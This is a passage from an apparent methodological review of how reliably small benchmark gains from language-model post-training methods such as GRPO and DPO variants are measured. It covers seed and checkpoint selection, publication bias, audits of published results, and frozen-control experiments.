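The problem also affects comparisons between two trained models. After 150 steps, training with correct rewards led training with random rewards by about 13 points on MATH-500, but after 300 steps the lead was under 8. Two methods that bring out the same existing ability at different speeds can therefore show a gap of several points, which shrinks if training continues.

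A benchmark may be a poor measure of general ability even if it never leaked. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (Chen, Zhang et al.) found that training on a benchmark's own training questions gives nearly the same score as training on its test questions. A high score on such a benchmark can't show whether the improvement would carry over to different problems.

### The best of several scores

Suppose a training run produces ten equally good checkpoints, and their measured scores are normally distributed around the same true value. Let Φ(x) be the probability that one score is less than x standard deviations above that value. The probability that all ten scores are below that point is Φ(x)¹⁰, which reaches one half at x = 1.5. On average, the highest of the ten scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value.

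The table gives this excess for other numbers of checkpoints. The last two columns convert it to AIME points, using the rollout errors calculated earlier (2.0 points at avg@8 and 1.0 at avg@32).

| Scores to choose from | Excess, in standard deviations | AIME at avg@8 | AIME at avg@32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.1 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
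| 20 | 1.87 | 3.7 | 1.9 |
| 40 | 2.16 | 4.3 | 2.2 |

Real checkpoints are not equally good, so choosing the best one also finds some real quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of τ, the measurement error is σ and e is the excess from the table, then

inflation = e × σ² / √(σ² + τ²)

With ten checkpoints and τ and σ both at 1 point, the chosen one scores 2.2 points above the average checkpoint, and half of that lead is luck. Retesting it with new rollouts on the same questions removes the sampling luck, but not any luck from the choice of questions.

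Robert and Qader give an example from the paper that introduced on-policy self-distillation, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the solution. The reported score on AIME 2025 rose from 36.7% to 43.9% by step 50, the best checkpoint. By the end of training it was 41.1%, which reduces the gain from 7.2 points to 4.4. Some of the later decline may be real, since the method is known to damage models that train for too long.

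### Choosing seeds, settings and benchmarks

The same table applies to training seeds, but σ must include the variation between runs. If σ is 1 point, reporting the best of three seeds raises the score by 0.8 points on average.

The excess can be far larger when a few runs behave differently from the rest. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, 16 runs gained an average of 4.5 points, but one of them rose from 13.5% to 80.0%. That run accounts for 66.5 of the 72 points gained across all 16, and the other fifteen gained an average of about 0.4 points. If a paper showed only the best run, the method would appear to add 66.5 points, while a typical repeat would gain almost nothing. Mao and colleagues report both the best and the typical result because they want to know what a model can reach as well as what it usually does.

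Tuning hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, gives researchers more scores to choose from. Each setting needs its own training run, so σ includes training and rollout error, which together came to 1.4 points in the earlier AIME example. Suppose researchers try 20 settings for their own method and two for the baseline, then report the best test score of each. Even if the methods are equally good and the settings make no real difference, their method will lead by an average of (1.87 − 0.56) × 1.4, or 1.8 points.

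Choosing the settings on separate questions would remove that luck, but the comparison would still be partly unfair. Settings usually matter, so a method tuned with 20 attempts is more likely to be near its best than one tuned with two. The difference in their scores then partly reflects how much effort the researchers put into tuning each method.

Selecting benchmarks has a similar effect. Suppose someone tests a method that produces no real gain on seven independent benchmarks, each with a standard error of 2.2 points for the gain, and reports the four best results. The expected average gain across those four is 0.62 standard errors, or 1.4 points.

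The choice of model can matter even more. Shao and colleagues tried two published methods on ten models. One method learns from the majority answer to each test question, and the other trains on a single example. Both worked well on Qwen models but often gave no gain on Llama and OLMo2. Qwen is the usual choice in this field, so researchers who use only Qwen may not be deliberately picking a favorable model, but the published gains still come from a model family that almost any reward improves.

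### Publishing only the winners

Selective publication can also inflate reported gains, even if every group runs one experiment and reports it honestly. If the standard error is 2.2 points, as in the worked example at the start, and papers appear only when the new method beats the old one, half of the methods with no true gain would be published, with an average reported gain of 1.8 points. About two thirds of the methods with a true gain of one point would be published, and their reported gains would average 2.2 points, making them hard to distinguish from the methods with no true gain.

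Requiring statistical significance keeps out most methods that don't work, but it exaggerates the remaining gains more, because small gains reach significance only when chance inflates them (the winner's curse). With the same standard error, methods with a true gain of one point that passed the test would have an average published gain of 5.3 points.

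## Published gains measured again under one protocol

If weak baselines and selective reporting inflate published gains, the gains should shrink when other researchers measure them again. Two audits tested this. Hochlehnert and colleagues evaluated models that other groups had already trained, using one protocol for all of them. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained about 240 new models with one codebase. Both audits concluded that many methods add little, but several of the methods they dismissed appear to help in their own data, and neither audit could reliably detect a one-point gain.

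### Reasoning models on six benchmarks

Hochlehnert and colleagues ran every model on the same type of rented GPU, with one evaluation framework and decoding settings tuned for each model. They used ten evaluation seeds on AIME'24, AIME'25 and AMC'23, and three on MATH-500, Minerva (university-level science and mathematics) and OlympiadBench. They capped responses at 32,768 tokens, or 4,096 for models based on Qwen2.5-Math.

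The largest set of models in the audit starts from R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its much larger R1. Other research teams then trained nine versions of it with reinforcement learning. The table shows five of these versions and their gains over the starting model, in points.

| Model | AIME'24 (%) | Gain ± standard error | AIME'25 (%) | Gain ± standard error | Average gain, six benchmarks |
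|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 28.7 | – | 22.3 | – | – |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 0.2 ± 2.4 | 21.3 | −1.0 ± 2.1 | 0.6 ± 0.6 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 3.3 ± 2.4 | 24.0 | 1.7 ± 2.1 | 3.1 ± 0.6 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 6.0 ± 2.3 | 24.0 | 1.7 ± 2.6 | 1.9 ± 0.7 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 7.6 ± 2.0 | 27.0 | 4.7 ± 2.0 | 4.5 ± 0.6 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 8.3 ± 2.6 | 30.3 | 8.0 ± 2.1 | 4.6 ± 0.7 |

The scores come from the audit. The standard errors are calculated here from the standard deviations of single runs that Hochlehnert and colleagues report, such as 4.8 points for R1-Distill-1.5B on AIME'24 and 5.5 for STILL-3. With ten runs of each model, the standard error of the difference is √((4.8² + 5.5²)/10), or 2.3 points. These standard errors cover only the randomness from sampling answers to a fixed set of questions.

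Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly. They found no significant improvement for Open-RS or STILL-3. They describe the gains of II-Thought and FastCuRL as modest and report that these gains did not carry over significantly to AIME'25.

The recalculated errors support a less pessimistic reading. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME'24 is 2.6 standard errors, and a gain that large would occur by chance about 2% of the time, although its gain on AIME'25 is much smaller. FastCuRL's gain on AIME'25 is 2.3 standard errors. Across all six benchmarks, FastCuRL improved as much as DeepScaleR.

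Because nine models are tested, the significance threshold should be stricter, at about 0.6%. At that threshold, STILL-3's gains are not significant on either AIME'24 or the six-benchmark average, while the average gains of II-Thought, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR are clearly significant. All nine comparisons use the same runs of the starting model, so if those runs happened to score low, every gain in the table is too large.

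Any claim about gains on future contests must also account for error from the choice of questions. The results of Gkountouras and colleagues imply that this adds 3.4 points of error per contest for their method. If it adds the same here, DeepScaleR's gain averaged over the two AIME years is 2.8 standard errors, FastCuRL's is 2.2 and STILL-3's is 1.3.

The audit also appears to include an accidental repeat measurement. A separate table on pass@k gives DeepScaleR's pass@1 gain on AIME'25 as 4.4 points instead of 8.0. If the two figures come from separate runs, sampling error can explain the difference, and the true gain probably lies between them. In the same table, the gain on AIME'24 is 9.0 points for pass@1 but only 0.2 for pass@10, so training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

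### What "within the variance range" means

Hochlehnert and colleagues write in a figure caption that the improvements "fall entirely within the variance range" of the starting model, and that this suggests the methods do not significantly outperform it. But finding improvements within that range does not necessarily support this conclusion.

The range in the figure describes single runs. R1-Distill-1.5B averages 28.7% on AIME'24 with a standard deviation of 4.8, so about 95% of its runs should score between 19% and 38%. DeepScaleR's average of 37.0% falls inside that range, so one lucky run of the starting model could match it. But the average of ten runs has a standard error of only 1.5 points, so the starting model's ten-run average is very unlikely to reach 37.0% by chance.

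More seeds would not narrow this range, but enough of them would make even a small true difference statistically significant. The range is the right comparison only when a published score comes from one run.

### No detected gain and no gain

A result that is not significant does not rule out a useful gain. Open-RS1's gain on AIME'24 has a 95% interval from −4.9 to 5.3 points. This excludes the gains of 10 to 15 points that its developers reported, but it is consistent with no gain, a gain of one point, or even a gain of four.

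Averaging over six benchmarks narrows the interval to between −0.7 and 1.9 points. Open-RS1 therefore probably improved by less than two points, but nobody can tell from these results whether it improved by one. Hochlehnert and colleagues correctly report that they found no significant improvement, but they claim more than that when they write that most of these models show no "meaningful performance improvements".

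Showing that a gain is negligible takes an equivalence test. Researchers first choose the smallest gain δ that would matter, then test whether the true difference is inside the range from −δ to δ. If the true difference is zero and both models' runs have standard deviation σ, the number of runs per model needed for an 80% chance of success is

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ²/δ² ≈ 17.1 σ²/δ²

With σ at 4.8 points and δ at one point, this gives about 400 runs per model on AIME'24, compared with ten in the audit.

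*The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), which introduces a GRPO variant called VEPO, reports such a result more cautiously. The 7B VEPO model led a rival method, AEPO, by 0.4 points on pass@32, with a 95% interval from −0.3 to 1.1. The paper calls VEPO competitive with AEPO and does not claim a significant advantage. The interval also makes a lead of more than about one point unlikely.

### What one released checkpoint can show

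The audit tested one released model per method, possibly the best of several runs, so its evaluation seeds don't measure variation between training runs. In Cao and colleagues' experiments, that variation was enough to reverse Cue-GRPO's one-point lead on pass@1.

Large gains are less likely to disappear when the training seed changes. *The Illusion of Diversity* reports a standard deviation across training seeds of 0.4 to 0.6 points for an average over six mathematics benchmarks. If DeepScaleR's recipe varies by a similar amount, an ordinary unlucky run would still improve by several points. Adding this variation for STILL-3 would reduce its average gain from 2.6 standard errors to about 2.1. The starting model adds no training variation to either comparison because every run starts from the same weights.

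### Larger gains, and the fall on AIME'25

Reinforcement learning produced larger gains when it started from base models that had not yet learned to follow instructions. Supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces (worked solutions written by a stronger model) also improved scores substantially.

| Model | Training | AIME'24 (%) | AIME'25 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base model | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
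| LIMR | Reinforcement learning from that base | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | Reinforcement learning from that base | 28.0 | 8.8 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | Qwen's own post-training | 15.7 | 10.7 | 82.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base model | 3.3 | 0.0 | 64.6 |
| Open Reasoner Zero | Reinforcement learning from that base | 19.7 | 15.7 | 83.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen's own post-training | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
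| OpenThinker | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |

Oat-Zero's gain of 15.1 points on MATH-500 is far too large to be explained by sampling error, though the base model's starting score may again be too low. Shao and colleagues got 68.8% from the same model with a different prompt, and measured from that score the gain would be about ten points.

Hochlehnert and colleagues write that Open Reasoner Zero is the only model trained with reinforcement learning that beats Qwen's instruction-tuned model by large margins on every benchmark. Their table shows one exception, Minerva, where Open Reasoner Zero scored 31.6% and Qwen's model scored 34.9%.

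The audit also concludes that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. OpenThinker's gains of 18 and 19 points over Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the two AIME years do support the value of reasoning traces. But models such as OpenThinker learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, while models trained with reinforcement learning mostly learned from their own attempts. R1-Distill-1.5B had already been fine-tuned on R1's solutions, so later training had less to add. The audit therefore compares sources of training data as much as training methods.

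Their other evidence for weak generalisation is that gains fell between AIME'24 and AIME'25. This evidence is weak for the R1-Distill-1.5B group. If we exclude the two versions trained mainly for shorter answers, the average gain fell from 4.1 points on AIME'24 to 2.6 on AIME'25, a fall of 1.6 points before rounding, with a standard error of 2.4. Even STILL-3's fall from 6.0 to 1.7 is only 1.2 standard errors, although one gain is significant by itself and the other isn't.

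The contrast is much clearer for LIMR and Oat-Zero, which gained 10.0 and 7.3 points on the 2024 problems and nothing on the 2025 problems. Rollout error can't explain differences that large. The choice of questions may contribute, and so may contamination, which Wu and colleagues found in the 2024 problems but not in the 2025 ones.

### Twenty versions of DPO

The models in the first audit differ in training data, compute and starting weights as well as in algorithm. Li removed most of these differences by training models with every method in one framework, with the same data and optimiser. Li started from Qwen2.5 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The models generated preference pairs from GSM8K's training problems, and Li tested the trained models on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems with greedy decoding.

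The main experiment on loss functions compared DPO with 19 variants at 1.5 billion parameters, using five seeds for each. With 19 comparisons, the Bonferroni threshold is p = 0.0026. No variant scored significantly higher than DPO, and SimPO scored significantly lower. The table shows selected results, with ordinary 95% intervals calculated from the reported means and standard deviations.

| Variant | Score (%) | Standard deviation | Lead over DPO, in points | 95% interval | p |
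|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.9 | 0.6 | +4.1 | 1.3 to 6.9 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.6 | 1.8 | +3.9 | 0.8 to 6.9 | 0.019 |
| IPO | 52.4 | 0.8 | +2.6 | −0.2 to 5.4 | 0.061 |
| KTO | 50.5 | 2.1 | +0.7 | −2.5 to 3.9 | 0.62 |
| DPO | 49.8 | 2.3 | – | – | – |
| SimPO | 38.2 | 2.1 | −11.5 | −14.7 to −8.3 | below 0.0001 |

Li concludes that changes to the loss function yield negligible gains and that practitioners can safely use ordinary DPO. But the experiment was too imprecise to rule out one-point gains. ORPO, which adds a preference term to supervised fine-tuning, led by 4.1 points, and even that lead wasn't statistically significant. For 16 of the 19 variants, the 95% interval includes a gain of a point or more.

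The paper claims 80% power to detect differences of one point, which it equates with 0.8 standard deviations. But DPO's standard deviation is 2.27, so 0.8 standard deviations is 1.8 points. Five seeds per method would detect a 1.8-point difference only about 20% of the time at the 5% level, and about 2% of the time after the correction. For 80% power, the difference would have to be about 4.6 points before the correction and 7.7 after it.

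The correction is reasonable, and ORPO and DPOP also fall short of significance under less strict corrections. But the sweep used too few seeds to reliably detect a one-point difference at the corrected threshold, which would take about 150 runs per method. The 100-run sweep used 30 GPU-hours, so 150 runs for each of 20 methods would take about 900. At Li's assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that would cost roughly $2,700.

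### A seed that changed nothing

Li discovered late in the project that changing the training seed had no effect on most runs. The framework shuffled the training examples with a PyTorch component whose own seed defaults to 0, and it never passed the training seed to that component. Every repeat therefore saw the same examples in the same order. Since full fine-tuning starts from fixed weights, the runs produced identical models. DPO at 1.5 billion parameters scored exactly 51.18% with three different seeds.

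After fixing the fault, Li retrained five methods with three seeds each. DPO's average fell to 49.1%, about two points below the score that had seemed perfectly reproducible. IPO averaged 52.2%, and each of its three runs beat all three DPO runs. A gap that large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. This smaller experiment therefore gives some evidence that a variant can beat DPO, at least with Li's settings.

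It is unclear how far the fault affected the 20-method sweep. The paper states that 12 of the methods ended with identical losses under all five seeds, yet their scores vary in the results table. Identical models should get nearly identical scores under greedy decoding. Either the statement describes runs from before the fix, or something other than training produced part of the variation. DPO's standard deviation was 2.27 points in the sweep but about 0.75 in the three corrected runs.

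The fault remains in the results for 7 billion parameters, where the table gives a standard deviation of 0.0 over two seeds for DPO, SimPO and supervised fine-tuning. Those results amount to one run per method, and half of the paper's most striking finding depends on them.

### A reversal that depends on the grader

The rankings reversed between 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. At the smaller size, supervised fine-tuning was the best of the five methods that learn from a fixed dataset, and SimPO was the worst. At the larger size, SimPO came first with 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning came last with 76.4%.

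These scores use strict extraction. Li also reports scores under flexible extraction, which accepts answers outside the requested format.

| Size | Model | Strict (%) | Flexible (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Starting model | 10.7 | 62.9 |
| 3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.0 | 44.3 |
| 3B | DPO | 16.5 | 42.9 |
| 3B | SimPO | 6.9 | 40.6 |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| 7B | DPO | 83.9 | 85.0 |
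| 7B | IPO | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| 7B | KTO | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| 7B | SimPO | 85.8 | 81.0 |

At 7 billion parameters, SimPO drops from first to fourth when the extraction rule changes from strict matching to taking the last number, and the gap between the best and worst methods falls from 9.4 points to 4.7. Supervised fine-tuning still goes from first at the smaller size to last at the larger, so part of the reversal remains. SimPO perhaps scored higher under strict extraction because it often gave the right answer in the requested format and then kept writing, which can leave a different number at the end.

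The choice of extraction method matters even more at 3 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning appears to improve the starting model by 7 points under strict extraction, but makes it 19 points worse under flexible extraction. All three trained models scored lower than the starting model under flexible extraction.

Li acknowledges the format problem but still bases the main conclusions on the strict scores, including an estimate that model size matters about 50 times as much as the loss function. Much of the apparent benefit of size comes from the 3B model's failure to follow the format. The prompts also differed, with no worked examples for the smallest model and eight for the 1.5B and 7B models.

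A second claimed reversal has even less support. On MATH, the five methods tested at 1.5 billion parameters scored between 26.5% and 27.0%, and SimPO rose from last to second. The spread is 0.54 points, or 27 of 5,000 problems, but the difference between two independent scores at this level has a standard error of 0.9 points, so any order would be unsurprising. The small spread does support the narrower claim that large differences on GSM8K did not carry over to harder mathematics.

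All of these experiments used Qwen2.5 models trained on grade-school mathematics, and Li lists the single model family as a limitation. The random-reward experiments showed that results on Qwen may not hold for other families.

### Tuning each loss separately

Li kept one setting for each variant instead of tuning it. In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025), Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues tuned eight preference losses separately, usually trying four learning rates and at least six values of β. They trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using about 651 GPU-days. *PORT* (2024), a paper on training models with correct and corrupted reasoning steps, also tuned each method. The table compares leads over DPO on GSM8K, in points.

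| Experiment | Settings | IPO | KTO | ORPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Qwen 1.5B | Fixed | +2.6 | +0.7 | +4.1 | −11.5 |
| Li, Qwen 7B | Fixed | −2.5 | −3.6 | – | +2.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 7B | Tuned | −0.6 | – | +0.1 | −4.0 |
| Gorbatovski and colleagues, Qwen 14B | Tuned | −0.8 | – | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| *PORT* | Tuned | −2.5 | −4.3 | −3.5 | – |

No variant beats DPO in every experiment, and variants clearly lead DPO only in the experiments with fixed settings. After tuning, the largest lead over DPO in the table is 0.1 points. Some published gains over DPO may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline, although model size and training data also differ between the rows.

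SimPO's 11.5-point drop probably reflects Li's settings more than the method. SimPO's training loss is −log σ(β × Δ − γ), where Δ is the average log-probability per token of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. The ratio γ/β is the target for Δ. Li used a γ of 0.5 and a β of 0.1, which gives a target of 5. To reach it, the tokens of the preferred answer would have to be about e⁵, or 150, times as probable on average as those of the rejected answer. The best ratios that Gorbatovski and colleagues found were between 0.05 and 0.8, and their best β for Qwen was 20.

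The losses still differed after tuning. Gorbatovski and colleagues divided them into pairwise losses, which depend on the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers, and pointwise losses, which raise one score and lower the other separately. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO are pairwise. On Arena-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B models trained with the four pairwise losses had win rates from 19.0% to 21.5%, and those trained with the four pointwise losses had win rates from 13.5% to 17.3%. If the type of loss made no difference, all four pairwise losses would rank above all four pointwise losses only once in 70 times.

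The same separation appeared with Mistral 7B and on mathematics with Qwen 14B, where the average gap was only 1.5 points. With smaller models, it was absent or mixed. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise losses use some of a model's capacity to shift the scores of both answers to a prompt together, which doesn't help it tell them apart.

They could detect this small difference without repeating any training runs because the four losses of each type served as rough repeats. This design doesn't let them rank the losses within a type. They also appear to have chosen each method's settings by its benchmark results, which favours methods with more settings to try. As a check, they averaged the results of each method's three best settings on Llama 3.1 8B, and every pairwise loss still beat every pointwise one.

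### Broader comparisons and changing winners

Even thousands of training runs don't guarantee a precise comparison. In *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model more than 3,500 times to compare 17 algorithms. Nearly all of that effort went into searching for good settings. They then compared each algorithm's best model with the starting model on only 200 prompts.

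With 200 prompts and win rates near 69%, two algorithms whose scores are unrelated must differ by about 13 points for a reliable result. The judge was only about 70% accurate. If its mistakes were equally common in both directions, a true gap of one point would be measured as 0.4 points. The paper does not report how much results vary between training seeds. GRPO's 75% on summarisation, compared with 69% for DPO, is therefore weak evidence that GRPO is better.

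Larger changes between tasks are more convincing. The 7B model judged IPO the winner in 69% of summarisation comparisons but only 51% of those on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness, a drop of 3.7 standard errors. DPO won 69% on both tasks.

Two less detailed comparisons also found no consistent winner. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) tested variants on four Mistral and Llama starting models, and the best method depended on the model and benchmark. In *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026), IPO, CPO, KTO and ORPO did not consistently beat DPO at writing product reviews. Together with the tuned results, these comparisons make it unlikely that any common variant is generally better than DPO, though one may be better for a particular model and task.

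### Gains that held across training seeds

Some recent methods have kept their gains when both the method and its baseline were trained with several seeds, a test that most of these comparisons left out. *The Illusion of Diversity* reports training both GRPO and VEPO with the same three seeds. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks at avg@32, VEPO led by 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points with a 1.5B model, and by 2.3, 2.4 and 1.9 with a 7B model. Even if the runs are treated as unpaired, the 95% intervals for the lead are about 1.0 to 3.4 points for the 1.5B model and 1.3 to 3.2 for the 7B model.

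The paper also tested a version of VEPO that differed only in ignoring the probability the model assigns to an answer. This control scored 1.1 to 1.5 points lower than full VEPO in all six pairs of runs. The paired intervals for the difference are 1.0 to 1.7 points for the smaller model and 1.0 to 1.4 for the larger. Three seeds per model were enough to detect the difference because the two versions' scores rose and fell together across seeds, although three pairs give only a rough estimate of how closely they did so.

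*Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) is a counterexample to the claim that no variant beats DPO. Its method beat ordinary DPO by 3.9 to 4.6 points, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5 points across three training seeds. The smallest lead is more than nine standard errors, so seed variation can't explain it. Both papers tested their own methods, which gave the researchers more reason to tune those methods than the baselines. The DPO variant also replaces yes-or-no preferences with graded scores, and some of its gain may come from that extra information.

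## Experiments that can establish a one-point gain

An experiment can establish a one-point gain only if it would rarely show one when the model hasn't improved. Researchers can measure how often these false gains appear by using a frozen control, which is a copy of the starting model that gets no further training but goes through the same evaluation as the trained model. Any change in the copy's results is measurement error.

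### The frozen control

In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used frozen controls to audit self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers. They gave Qwen3-8B, without any self-training, the same 200 MATH-500 problems twice with greedy decoding. With 64 requests running at once, 16 verdicts (8.0%) changed between right and wrong. When they sent requests one at a time, four (2.0%) changed. Batching therefore causes most of the changes, and the rest probably come from the hosted server, where users can't prevent them.

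If 8.0% of verdicts change, the difference between two average scores on 200 problems has a standard error of √(0.08/200), or 2.0 points. In another pair of runs, nine of the untrained model's verdicts changed from correct to incorrect and six changed from incorrect to correct, so the model appeared to get 1.5 points worse.

Sampling many answers per problem makes a model's average score much steadier. With 128 sampled answers for each of 60 AIME problems, the untrained model's published scores range only from 17.6% to 18.3%, which is precise enough to detect a one-point difference between two particular models. It isn't enough to show whether a training method works, because scores from an untrained model don't include the variation between training runs. Across three training seeds, fine-tuning on majority-vote answers changed the AIME score by +3.3, −1.5 and +0.7 points, an average gain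 of 0.8 points with a 95% interval from −5.1 to 6.8.

A claim about a recipe therefore also requires training the baseline again. Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe changing the seed as the control condition, because it shows what differences appear when the recipe stays the same. Someone comparing a new method with GRPO could train GRPO with two seeds, treat the second run as the "new method", and measure its gain over the first.

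### Seven measurement failures

Xu and colleagues mainly wanted to know which individual problems a model starts or stops solving during training. They found seven ways to get this wrong and gave an example of each from their own experiments.

| Failure | Misleading result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer per problem | An untrained model loses 1.5 problems for each one it gains | Estimate success rates from many rollouts |
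| One correct answer in 128 counts as a new ability | An untrained model "learns" 7 of 25 unsolved problems | Apply the same rule to a frozen control |
| Fixed token limit | The most effective method appears to destroy the most ability, because its answers become longer | Record how many answers hit the limit |
| Too few problems | Two methods appear equal after a pilot with a tenth of the changes needed | Calculate power first |
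| One training seed | One self-training method appears less harmful than another | Train with at least three seeds |
| Ten prompts in a safety test | Refusals of harmful requests appear to fall by 10 points | Use more prompts; the fall disappeared with 50 |
| One run of the frozen control | A stricter rule appears to remove all false discoveries | Repeat the control |

The last failure arose while they were correcting the second. Each of the seven problems that the untrained model had "learned" was counted because of a single correct answer, so requiring two seemed sufficient. But across 110 comparisons between evaluations of the untrained model, the stricter rule still counted 5.8% of unsolved problems as learned. These comparisons required no extra evaluations, because every training experiment began with an evaluation of the untrained model, and eleven evaluations give 110 ordered pairs.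 Four evaluations would have been too few for a reliable estimate, while nine gave nearly the same estimate as eleven.

### A test against pooled baseline runs

Xu and colleagues then replaced the rule with a statistical test. They pooled the untrained model's eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 answers per AIME problem. For each problem, they used Fisher's exact test to calculate how likely a model with an unchanged success rate would be to do at least as well as the trained model did in its 128 answers. They also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%.

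To check the test, they held out each evaluation of the untrained model in turn and treated it as if it came from the trained model. The test detected no gain in any of the eleven cases, but with so few cases, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 24% per evaluation.

Distillation, here fine-tuning on correct answers from the much larger gpt-oss-120b, passed the test. On 22 problems that the untrained model had solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, it produced significant gains on 8 to 11, depending on the seed. Three forms of self-training improved at most two of the 22 in any run:

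- fine-tuning on the model's majority answers
- fine-tuning on its own answers that matched the reference
- reinforcement learning with the majority answer as the reward

Distillation also raised the overall score far more, by 13 to 16 points, but in a regression this larger gain did not explain its advantage on the rarely solved problems. On the ten problems that the untrained model had never solved, distillation and self-training did not differ significantly. All training was short and used one model family, so longer self-training might do better.

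The reinforcement-learning runs varied most. Three runs with different seeds trained on the same problems in the same order, and after one round the models scored 20.8%, 0.0% and 29.5%. A researcher who trained only the third model and stopped after that round would have reported a gain of 11 points. The second model had already collapsed into endless repetition, and the other two collapsed in later rounds.

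### Small gains in repeated training runs

VEPO, the GRPO variant from *The Illusion of Diversity*, provides the best evidence for a small gain. It adds a term to GRPO's objective that makes correct answers more probable, especially those the model is currently unlikely to produce. VEPO's lead over GRPO ranges from 1.9 to 2.4 points and averages 2.2 at each model size. The paired 95% intervals over the three seeds are 1.8 to 2.6 points for the 1.5B model and 1.5 to 2.9 for the 7B model.

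Tuning could have favoured VEPO, because the researchers chose the strength of the new term from five values on held-out questions. But the simplified version that ignored answer probabilities had the same tuning budget and still did worse. This version led GRPO by 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7 points at the smaller size and by 1.2, 1.1 and 0.7 at the larger. The paired intervals for these leads are 0.5 to 1.1 points at the smaller size and 0.3 to 1.7 at the larger. This comes close to establishing a one-point gain, but the result depends on pairing the seeds.

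The researchers also retrained the 1.5B models with deliberate errors in the reward. When the grader wrongly rejected or accepted 5% or 10% of answers, VEPO's lead, averaged over three seeds, was still 2.0 to 2.1 points.

The gain is less certain to extend to other benchmarks. VEPO led on all six at both model sizes, but the leads ranged from 0.1 to 5.9 points. If we treat the six as a sample of possible benchmarks, the 95% interval for the average lead is about 0 to 4.4 points at 1.5B and 0.9 to 3.6 at 7B.

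Three seeds can also give similar scores by chance. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning outside language models, found that on two tasks 20 seeds gave a wider interval than three. The VEPO code is not public, which makes it harder for others to run more seeds.

#### Why thousands of questions can't replace training runs

*Perturb the Thought, Not the Pixels* (Jerge, Pelczar and Downes, 2026) reports a smaller gain with a much lower p-value. Its method, NC-GRPO, trains a model that reads both images and text. For half of each group of rollouts, it adds random noise to the model's internal state just before the answer begins, which makes the answers more varied. Averaged over five benchmarks totaling about 10,000 questions, NC-GRPO beat GRPO by 1.0 points with one seed and 0.7 with another.

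McNemar's test compares two models using only the questions that exactly one of them answers correctly, and checks whether the split is more uneven than chance would explain. The test gave a p-value of 0.00027 on the 21,342 question records pooled from both seeds, and p-values of 0.0007 and 0.09 on the two seeds separately.

The pooled test treats each record as separate evidence. This is reasonable for predicting whether the same trained models would keep their order on more questions of the same kind. But the records come from only two NC-GRPO models and two GRPO models, and one favorable seed can raise the scores on thousands of records at once. If two GRPO runs truly differed by half a point because of their seeds, the same test would, with enough questions, show a highly significant difference between them, even though both used the same method.

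For a claim about new training runs, the sample is two gains, 1.0 and 0.7 points. If the methods were equally good, the same one would win with both seeds half the time. The paired 95% interval runs from −1.1 to 2.8 points. Jerge and colleagues also trained a third variant twice, and estimating seed variation from all three pairs of runs gives an unpaired interval of about 0.1 to 1.6 points. But the published figures are rounded, and the unrounded ones could put the lower end below zero.

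Jerge and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not measure seed variance. Their other results are mixed. A newer model gained 1.3 points in a single run, and a smaller one gained nothing. One noise level scored 1.3 points below GRPO, although the levels on either side scored above GRPO.

#### Two similar gains with different certainty

In *Learning Beyond What You Sample*, Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) trained every model three times with GRPO and three times with their own method, GRAFT. GRAFT trains two different models together. When all of one model's rollouts for a problem fail, it can learn from the other's. The intervals below are calculated from the paper's published standard deviations, which are in points.

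| Model (partner) | GRPO deviation | GRAFT deviation | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B (Qwen3-1.7B) | 1.48 | 0.85 | 3.97 | 1.2 to 6.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (SmolLM3-3B) | 0.16 | 0.33 | 1.86 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| OctoThinker-3B (Qwen3-1.7B) | 0.22 | 0.24 | 2.05 | 1.5 to 2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (OctoThinker-3B) | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.99 | 0.3 to 1.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B (OctoThinker-3B) | 1.48 | 0.31 | 0.91 | −1.5 to 3.3 |
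| OctoThinker-3B (SmolLM3-3B) | 0.22 | 1.07 | 1.42 | −0.3 to 3.2 |

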